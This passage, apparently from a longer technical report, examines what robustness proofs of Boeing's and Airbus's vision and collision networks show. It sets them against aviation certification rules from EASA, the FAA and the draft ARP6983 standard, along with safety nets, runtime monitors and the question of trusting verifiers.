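In their 2023 paper, Kouvaros and colleagues required every key point to stay on exactly the same pixel. In each heatmap, the original pixel's score has to remain higher than the scores of the other 12,543, which makes about 200,000 comparisons for the 16 points. The team tested three kinds of change on 20 randomly selected images. A brightness change adds the same number to every pixel, and a contrast change multiplies every pixel by the same number. White noise changes each pixel independently by up to ε. With a limit of three hours per problem, the results were:

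| Change | Range | Robust | Not robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.0005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| White noise | 10⁻¹³ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| White noise | 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| White noise | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

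The paper defines contrast as multiplication by a factor α and gives ranges for α around 0, but multiplying by 0 would turn the whole image black. The ranges make sense as changes from 1, so that ±0.05 means a factor between 0.95 and 1.05. This reading also fits the definition in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018), in which factors below 1 reduce contrast and factors above 1 increase it.

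The 2018 paper also explains why brightness should be checked separately. A noise radius large enough to include a visibly brighter image would also include images with so much noise that the right label is unclear. Checking brightness alone avoids this problem and also makes verification easier, because only one number varies, compared with 12,544 for noise. This probably explains why Venus settled every brightness and contrast problem in the 2023 study but timed out on 12 of the noise problems.

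Kouvaros and colleagues observe that the network withstood larger changes in contrast than in brightness. This is partly because a contrast change of a given size alters most pixels less. If pixels run from 0 to 1, adding 0.05 changes every pixel by 0.05, whereas multiplying by 1.05 changes a mid-grey pixel by 0.025 and a black one not at all. A brightness change of 0.001 is also one of the changes allowed within a noise radius of 0.001, so every network is at least as robust to brightness changes as to noise of the same size. Elboher and colleagues found a large gap between the two in the Airbus network, where 958 of the 1,097 images were robust to brightness changes of up to 0.5.

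The 2023 paper does not state the pixel scale either, and outsiders may find it hard to check. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on new data sets for vision-based landing, lists the Boeing study among work that typically relies on proprietary data or a single simulator. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a brightness change of 0.05 is about 13 grey steps. A passing cloud could easily cause that, so the four failures at this level are a practical concern. Two images had already failed at 0.0005, an eighth of a step, which suggests two pixels in a heatmap had almost equal scores.

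The noise proofs at radii of 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻⁸ cover almost no change to the image. Most networks use 32-bit numbers, which are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart between 0.5 and 1, so a pixel in that range cannot change by as little as 10⁻⁸. Rounding errors inside the network could also have a larger effect than the changes the proofs cover. Venus proved robustness for none of the images at the next radius in the study, 0.001, which is 100,000 times larger than 10⁻⁸.

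A radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey step, which is too small a change for an 8-bit camera to record. But each pixel of the reduced image corresponds to nearly 1,000 pixels of the original photograph. If Boeing's software averages those pixels without rounding, raising a quarter of them by one step produces a change of that size.

The researchers also limited the noise to neighbourhoods around the key points, to represent scenes in which only some parts are hard to see. At a radius of 0.01, the network was robust on all images for neighbourhoods of size 2 and on none for size 64. If size means the length of a side, sixteen 2 × 2 squares cover at most 64 of the 12,544 pixels, while a single 64 × 64 square covers about a third of the image. A radius of 0.01 also lets each pixel change by only about two and a half grey steps, far less than glare or snow on a marking would change it.

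### From key points to the aircraft's position

Kouvaros and colleagues did not measure how much any counterexample changed the calculated pose, or report how far the key points moved. They conclude that the network is likely to cause pose errors in service, because the altered images often look identical to the originals. The counterexamples prove that such images exist, but a search for the worst case cannot show how often they would occur.

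A shift of one pixel could matter because each pixel of the reduced image represents about 36 × 28 pixels of the photograph. With a lens that covers 60 degrees horizontally, one pixel spans about 10 metres at a distance of one kilometre. But PnP combines 16 points, so the others may partly compensate for an error in one.

Choosing a single pixel also makes key points jump. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and Carneiro, 2025) instead uses a "soft argmax", which averages pixel positions weighted by their scores. A small change in the scores moves the key point by a fraction of a pixel.

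Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), at Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing, later started from the pose error that a system can tolerate. In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, they criticised the 2023 study for leaving out PnP and covering only very slight changes. They estimated the pose of a parked airplane from an overhead picture with 23 key points, allowing errors of, for example, 10 degrees around each axis, 4 metres in two directions and 20 metres in the third.

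They then used a linear approximation of PnP to convert these limits into limits on the key points. The resulting limits linked the points together, which existing verifiers could not handle, so Luo and colleagues gave each point its own tolerance. These tolerances were small enough to keep the estimated pose error within its limits even if all the points moved in the worst directions at once.

Luo and Liu found a way to keep the links between key points' errors in *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026). Suppose the pose is acceptable if the errors of two key points add up to between −1 and 1 pixel. With separate whole-pixel tolerances, one point can move by a pixel and the other can't move at all. A joint limit also accepts errors of 2 and −2, which cancel out.

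Luo and Liu compared the two approaches on brightness changes of up to one grey step. With the pose limits above, they certified 111 of 200 images using separate tolerances and 199 using joint limits. When they halved the pose limits, they certified none of 198 images using separate tolerances and all of them using joint limits. At a tenth of the original limits, they certified only 10 of 97 images using joint limits, although 91 passed a test with 100 random samples each. They attribute the gap to loose bounds in their method. Their proofs also rely on the linear version of PnP, so they guarantee the pose only approximately.

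The runway network might therefore do much better under a requirement stated in degrees and metres than under one that forbids any key point from moving, but nobody has published that check. The 2023 study also did not test changes in the camera's position or angle, which happen continually during a landing. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) addresses these changes by treating key-point detection, the selection of the most confident detection and the pose calculation as one chain. SAIL's *Paper on verification of key point detection accepted at KR2023* also lists requirements for whole systems among the Imperial group's goals.

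## What the proofs contribute to certification

Before an aircraft system enters service, its manufacturer has to convince a regulator that it is safe enough for its job. Under the ARP4754 guideline, engineers work out what would happen if each function failed and give the function a development assurance level (DAL). DAL A applies where a failure could be catastrophic, B where it would be hazardous, C where it would be major, D where it would be minor and E where it wouldn't affect safety. The software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for DAL A, 62 for DAL C and 26 for DAL D.

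Much of this work is tracing. Engineers have to trace each requirement, such as "sound a warning if cabin pressure falls below a set value", to the code that carries it out. They also trace the code back to the requirements, which exposes any code that no requirement covers. At DAL C and above, their tests have to run every statement in the program.

Training a network breaks this trace. Boeing's obstacle classifier has about 10,000 weights, and nobody can identify the ones that implement "report a person". Cofer notes that coverage also becomes uninformative. The program that runs a network is mostly a few loops that multiply and add, so a single photograph can exercise nearly all of it, whatever the weights are. Tests could therefore reach 100% coverage without revealing that the network had learned unwanted behavior.

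### The rules in late 2026

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to deal with this gap. Their slide presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the committee's draft standard, which would require evidence about the data, the training and the behaviour of the trained network, and would keep the existing standards for the ordinary software and hardware around it. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running networks, the standard should become an accepted way of complying with future European rules.

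The first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to DAL C. The three networks that Venus analysed meet the first condition, but the network that Boeing flew on the Caravan does not, because it learned by reinforcement. Whether the three would fit within DAL C depends on what else protects the aircraft. A network that was the only safeguard against landing on top of a truck would probably need a higher level.

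In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA also develops its technical thinking in non-binding concept papers. The third issue, released for comment in June 2026 (EASA, 2026),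 adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has instead started with specific uses of AI. Its 2024 roadmap concentrates on the evidence these would need, with broader standards to follow. In the meantime, applicants and the FAA settle each project's requirements through issue papers, which address questions the existing rules leave open.

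### EASA's demands and the Boeing proofs

The second issue of the concept paper, from 2024, is the most specific about formal methods. In it, EASA uses "stability" for roughly what local robustness measures: whether the output holds steady under disturbances such as sensor noise. "Robustness" in EASA's sense also includes adverse conditions such as snow and fog. Four of its objectives bear directly on the Boeing work:

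| Objective | What the applicant has to show | What the Boeing studies provide |
|---|---|---|
| LM-10 | The trained network meets its requirements | Little, since they check stability near correct answers |
| LM-12 | The network is stable throughout its operating domain | Proofs around sampled inputs |
| LM-13 | The network copes with adverse conditions and adversarial inputs | Counterexamples, and proofs for some brightness and contrast changes |
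| IMP-06 | Converting the network for the aircraft's computer does not damage its properties | Nothing, since they analyse the trained network |

For LM-13, EASA calls formal methods promising but "limited to local evaluations". It suggests using optimisation tools such as MILP solvers to find adversarial inputs, then retraining the network on them. Kouvaros and colleagues also propose retraining on the counterexamples Venus finds. For IMP-06, EASA expects that applicants will need specific verification methods, such as formal ones. EASA also tries out the concept paper's objectives on example systems, including an automatic taxiing system from a partnership with Boeing.

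*IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA's summary of its April 2023 report with Collins Aerospace, describes tests of formal methods on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Ground crews use the estimates to plan maintenance. EASA and Collins found that formal methods could provide evidence of stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of EASA's main objectives, but that the tools needed to scale better, especially for networks with many inputs. By 2026, the leading tools could solve every problem of this kind in the verification competition, but networks that process camera images have far more inputs.

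In their 2021 paper, Lomuscio and his co-authors wrote that formal verification can provide "assurance guarantees" for Boeing's two systems. This is accurate for the neighbourhoods that Venus proved robust. But they also called scalability "admittedly the biggest challenge" and listed further work on whole systems, richer specifications and monitoring in operation, all of which a certification case would need.

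### From sampled inputs to the operating domain

Venus proved that all 50 of the sampled no-collision cases were robust. If a share p of all no-collision cases is not robust, the chance that 50 random cases all pass is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.058. At 95% confidence, up to about 6% of no-collision cases could therefore still fail. The same reasoning gives about 14% for the obstacle images, based on the 20 that passed at the smallest radius, and about 12% for the collision cases, where two of the 50 failed at most of the radii.

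These limits apply only to situations like those in the sample, which the researchers drew from inputs the network had already handled correctly. The obstacle classifier had an overall error rate of about 30% on unaltered images.

Safety rules for large aircraft limit how often an aircraft function may fail per flight hour, whereas the 14% is the share of images for which some harmful change exists. A major failure, the kind associated with DAL C, should happen less than about once in 100,000 flight hours. DO-178C relies on disciplined development and does not translate a DAL into a failure probability for software.

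If a camera supplies 10 images per second and a single non-robust image can cause a major failure, no more than about one image in 3.6 billion may be non-robust. Showing this by random sampling would take about 11 billion successful proofs. At the 2,500 seconds that Venus needed for an average proof at the smallest radius, one computer would need about 850,000 years. This calculation is deliberately pessimistic. In practice, a non-robust image causes an error only if the harmful change occurs, and software can wait for several images to agree. The true requirement is therefore much less strict, but calculating it would require data on how often harmful changes occur in flight.

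Learning theory does not close the gap. EASA's concept paper gives a standard limit on how much higher a network's error rate can be on new inputs than on its n training examples:

√[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n].

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns a type of network can fit, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With d = 100,000, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.55. The error rate could then be up to 55 percentage points higher on new inputs than on those examples, so the limit is useless for certification. EASA says that limits for large networks are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data, and suggests using a large, separate test set instead.

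*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) also proposes a statistical route to certification, partly arguing that formal verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. That limit is too low as a general rule, since Venus proved properties of much larger Boeing networks, but the many timeouts at larger radii support a weaker version of the argument. The paper's other objection is that verifiers need full access to the weights, which Boeing could give Imperial but an outside inspector might not have.

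#### The Airbus study

A larger sample gives a much more precise estimate. In the Airbus taxiing study, Elboher and colleagues started from all 1,145 test images that the network classified correctly, which was 85.3% of the test set. With contrast changes of up to 10%, 1,103 were robust, which puts the non-robust share below about 5% at 95% confidence. With contrast changes of up to 50%, 839 were robust, and with changes of up to 90%, 241 were.

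They also combined brightness changes with noise, which is more realistic than testing each separately. They added an input b to the network and connected it to every pixel, so that pixel i became xᵢ + b. A verifier can then vary b for brightness and each xᵢ for noise. With noise of up to 0.05 alone, 235 images were robust. Also allowing brightness to vary by up to 0.1 reduced that number to 194, and allowing 0.5 reduced it to 52. Contrast can't be combined with noise in the same way because it would multiply two varying quantities, making the constraints nonlinear.

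Elboher and colleagues avoided nearly 60% of the verifier runs by reusing results, since the result for one size of change often determines the result for others. This makes larger samples practical, but it doesn't help with the images that fail. Airbus does not intend to use the current version of this network in its products.

#### Safety nets

For networks with few inputs, engineers can try to cover the whole domain. Using equal boxes would be slow even for Boeing's collision predictor. If its positions are in metres, a box with a radius of 1.5 is 3 metres wide. Covering every pair of positions in the 10-kilometre square would take about 3,333⁴, or 1.2 × 10¹⁴, boxes, before allowing for headings and speeds. A verifier can be faster if it starts with large regions and splits them only where necessary.

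Another approach is to store corrections for the network's mistakes. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center applied this to simplified versions of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, which chooses its advice from tables of precomputed scores. Even a heavily reduced table for one version takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have only 512 megabytes of memory. The researchers trained networks to imitate the tables, checked them at every grid point, and saved the correct advice in a small lookup table wherever a network gave different advice. In operation, the software checks the lookup table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

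The networks gave the right advice at 99.65% of the grid points in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. With the corrections added, agreement was 100%, and the two systems took up about 5 and 223 megabytes. A worse network needs a bigger lookup table of corrections, but the combined system is just as accurate at the grid points.

The guarantee does not cover the space between the points, where real aircraft will usually be. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net, from 2021, that used formal verification to cover that space. Its designers divided a restricted version of the problem into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes and tried to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout each one. If the verifiers couldn't confirm a box, its advice went into the lookup table, so a failed proof increased memory use but did not weaken the safety argument.

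This is probably the best use of formal verification in aviation so far, because it covers a whole domain and checks the networks' answers against the right ones. But the domain is small. The 2026 horizontal system fixes both aircraft's speeds, and each of its tables has 53,792 points, compared with the more than a billion that the researchers estimate for the full system. The method also depends on having a table of right answers, which nobody can write for every possible photograph of a runway.

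### Stability and correctness

EASA's LM-10 concerns whether a network meets its requirements, which a stability proof can't establish. But Venus can check any property that linear constraints can express, not just stability. An engineer could use it to check whether the collision predictor gives a probability above 0.75 throughout a region where two vehicles are on course to meet, and a proof that it does would be evidence for LM-10. The ForMuLA partners checked a property of this kind called monotonicity, which might mean that a sign of greater wear never increases a bearing's predicted life.

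Such requirements are much harder to write for images, because no formula picks out every set of pixels that shows a vehicle. In 2021, Lomuscio and his co-authors called for specifications beyond local robustness, especially for perception, and cited changes in contrast, saturation and rotation as examples of recent progress. These changes are more realistic, but the requirement is still that the network's answer should stay the same.

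Runway key points are a more hopeful case because engineers who know the camera's position and the runway's shape can calculate where each point should appear. They could then check the network's output against the correct locations instead of its own earlier answer. They would still need a mathematical description of the images the camera could produce from that position.

Cofer's 2023 roadmap makes the same division. He argued that regulators could treat a network at DAL D as a black box and test it against its requirements. He thought simple networks, whose inputs are a few well-defined numbers, might be certifiable even at DAL A. He thought formal methods could help by ruling out unintended behaviour in these networks. He excluded image networks from this route because complex networks could not yet meet the objectives. On this view, Boeing's collision predictor is a much better candidate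 for certification by proof than its two image networks.

### The rest of the aircraft

In flight, a network's output affects where the aircraft goes, which changes the network's next input. A small error can correct itself or grow. Closed-loop verification starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, then calculates every output the network could give and every state the aircraft could reach as a result. It repeats this for each time step and checks that no reachable state is a collision.

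Each step usually overestimates the set of reachable states, and the excess builds up until the result may be too loose to prove anything. Lomuscio and his co-authors also note that checking properties over unlimited time is often undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every case, so researchers usually verify a limited number of steps. Christensen and colleagues report that others have proved closed-loop properties of the simplified collision-avoidance systems. A camera makes this harder because the proof also needs a model of the image the camera would produce at each aircraft position. One of the 2026 competition's problem sets approaches this by joining a network that generates road images to one that uses those images to estimate distance.

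Runtime monitors avoid some of this difficulty by checking only what happens on the current flight. Valentin and colleagues adapted one from satellite navigation, where receivers compare signals to detect a faulty satellite. Their network estimates the position of each runway key point and the uncertainty of that estimate. The monitor calculates the aircraft pose that best fits all the points, then compares where the points should appear from that pose with where the network placed them. It rejects the result if the differences are too large relative to the estimated uncertainties.

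Boeing's 16 key points would give 32 image coordinates, and the pose has six unknowns, which leaves 26 independent checks. If the uncertainties are accurate, the sum of the squared disagreements should average 26 and exceed 39 only about 5% of the time. A point that is off by ten times its stated uncertainty would normally push the sum far above 39. But if all the points move together in a way that matches a different aircraft position, they still fit perfectly and the monitor doesn't detect the error. This could happen if the network located the points on a parallel runway.

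Monitors can also help with the DAL. If engineers write the monitor and its backup as conventional software, they can trace both to requirements in the usual way and rely less on the network. The monitor then has to recognise danger even when the network is wrong. That is easier when other aircraft broadcast their positions than when the only evidence is a camera image. Lomuscio and his co-authors wrote in 2021 that safe deployment "will also require runtime assurance methods", so they did not present proofs before flight as enough.

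### Trusting the verifier

A verifier's proof is usually about exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. With ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 0.6 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the next number the computer can represent is 16,777,218. Suppose one unit adds 16,777,216 to its input and the next unit subtracts it. In exact arithmetic, an input between 0.4 and 0.6 comes out unchanged, so a verifier can prove that the output is above 0.3, but the computer's output is 0.

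Trained networks are unlikely to contain anything so extreme, but smaller rounding errors matter when a decision is close or when the perturbation radius is tiny, as with the smallest noise radii in the 2023 study. The verifier also rounds its own calculations. If a unit's lowest possible value is slightly below zero and the verifier rounds it up to zero, it treats the unit as always active and might miss a counterexample. A verifier can avoid this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

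Regulators deal with faulty software tools through tool qualification, in which the applicant shows that a tool is reliable enough for its role. EASA (2026) explained that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone checks its output fully and independently, but does if people rely on its output unchecked. If the same principle applies to Venus, engineers would have to qualify it before relying on its proofs, but could use its counterexamples without qualifying it, because they can check these by running the network.

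One solution is for the verifier to write out a proof that a much simpler program can check. In the earlier proof that y > 0.3, one case required x to be at most 0.3 and the other required it to be at least 0.7, both outside the allowed range. A checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every possibility and that each contradicts the range, which it can do with exact fractions. Real proofs may contain very many cases, but each case still ends in a contradiction between linear constraints. Elboher and colleagues plan to use a version of Marabou that produces such proofs.

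Engineers could then qualify the small checker instead of the whole verifier and Gurobi. They would still have to show that the constraints describe the right network. Converting the weights to less precise numbers to save memory on the aircraft produces a different network, so they would have to repeat the proof or prove that the conversion preserves the property.
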